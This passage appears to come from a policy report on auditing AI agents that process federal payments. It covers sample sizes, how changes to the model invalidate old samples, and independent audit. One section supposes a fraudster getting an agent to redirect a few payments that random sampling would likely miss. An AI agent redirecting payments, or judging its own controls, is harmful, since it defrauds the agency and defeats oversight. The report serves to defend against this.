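For a control built into software, auditors may observe only one or a few instances. This makes sense for a fixed rule as long as nobody changes the code, so auditors also test who can change it. An agent is less consistent than a fixed rule, so auditors should test its checks on a sample of many cases, as they would test an employee's.

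### How many payments to check

Suppose an agent's drafts have a failure rate $p$, and an auditor checks $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding no failures is $(1-p)^n$. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of finding none in 59 payments would be:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

An auditor who finds no failures in 59 random payments can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. If one of the 59 fails, the sample no longer supports that conclusion. A sample that allows for one failure needs 93 payments to support it.

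The required sample grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Payments to check, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

The total number of payments hardly affects what a sample can show about the failure rate, provided the total is much larger than the sample, but it does affect how many payments could be wrong. At the Fiscal Service's volume of nearly 1.3 billion payments a year, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 1.3 million wrong payments, worth around $6 billion if they were of average size.

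The inspector general's auditors sampled 77 of 56,030 PAM schedules to check that different people had created and certified each one, and reported no exceptions. At the 90 percent confidence level they used, this result rules out a failure rate above about 3 percent, so more than 1,600 of the 56,030 schedules could still have failed the check. A computer can compare the two names on every schedule, so there is little reason to sample for this control. GAO points out that automated tools make it possible to test every item.

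Other checks need a person to read the invoice. At the pace of the Defense Department's review team in Columbus, about 11 vouchers a day, one person would need 272 working days to check 2,995 payments. Simple invoices would take much less time.

The arithmetic also holds only if the auditor recognizes every failure. If auditors spot only 70 percent of wrong payments, a clean sample of 59 supports a failure rate below about 7 percent, not 5. Auditors can measure how many failures they miss by having a colleague recheck some of the sample without seeing the first result.

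### When a sample goes out of date

A sample provides evidence about the payments the auditor drew it from. If an auditor tests drafts from January to June and the supplier updates the model on July 1, the result is weak evidence about the drafts in July. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but more of a particular kind, such as misreading credit notes. A change to the agent's instructions or tools can have the same effect.

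GAO tells auditors to consider how uniform a control is before they treat several offices or systems as one population. By the same reasoning, each combination of model and instructions should be its own population. An agency that wants to rule out a 0.1 percent failure rate would need about 3,000 new checks each time it changes the model or the instructions, or about 156,000 checks a year if it makes changes weekly.

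Few agencies have the resources to do this, so they have good reason to change their agents less often and make several changes at once. Before using a new version, they can also test it on past invoices with known answers. This takes little work and finds many faults, but past invoices won't include new kinds of fraud. Agencies should therefore keep the limits low until they have checked a fresh sample of real payments.

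### Why random samples miss targeted fraud

Sampling works well for finding common errors. The inspector general's sample, for example, turned up enough invalid taxpayer numbers to prompt the wider search. But a sample is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few payments out of many.

Suppose a fraudster gets an agent to redirect 20 payments out of a million. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 6 percent chance of including even one:

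$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{20} \approx 0.058$$

The auditor would have to check about 139,000 payments for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one theft. A clean sample of 3,000 would still be correct evidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.1 percent, since the true rate is 0.002 percent and consists entirely of thefts.

The duplicate international schedules were a similar problem, although those payments were a mistake. The auditors drew a random sample of 81 from 16,674 schedules, but they found the duplicates only when they filtered the full data for anomalies. Even if all six duplicates were among the 16,674, the sample had only about a 3 percent chance of including one. An auditor who did draw one might have seen nothing wrong, because each copy looks normal on its own.

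Auditors looking for fraud should search all payments for signs such as suppliers whose bank details changed shortly before a payment, several suppliers sharing one bank account, or amounts just below a review threshold. A clever fraudster will avoid the obvious signs, so auditors should vary their searches and keep them secret from the staff who run the agent.

### Who should audit

The office that runs an agent should test it constantly, but someone outside that office should decide whether the controls work. The office chose the agent and will have to explain any failures. It can influence the result without lying, for instance by testing on easy invoices or treating an error as a one-off. Letting the agent itself, or another agent the office controls, make that decision has the same problem.

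The agency's inspector general is the natural auditor of federal payments, and GAO audits across agencies. An inspector general can also hire an outside accounting firm, as long as the firm did not build or sell the agent. The audit team needs people who understand payments and people who can test AI systems.

Auditors should get their evidence from outside the operator's control where they can. If the operator supplies the list of payments to sample, auditors can never select a payment that is missing from it. GAO requires auditors to check that such a list is complete, which they could do by comparing it with Treasury's disbursement records. The inspector general asked the Fiscal Service to run the searches for invalid taxpayer numbers and unpaid debts. The results embarrassed the bureau, which makes them more believable, but auditors who suspect fraud should run such searches themselves.

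When a supplier runs the agent, the agency's auditors may have to rely on a report from the supplier's auditor. GAO requires a "type 2" report, which covers how well the controls worked over a period, not just their design on one date. The agency's auditors also have to check what the report leaves out. For example, a payment software supplier may use another company's language model and exclude that company's controls from the report. The agency's auditors then need separate evidence about the model, including when it changed.
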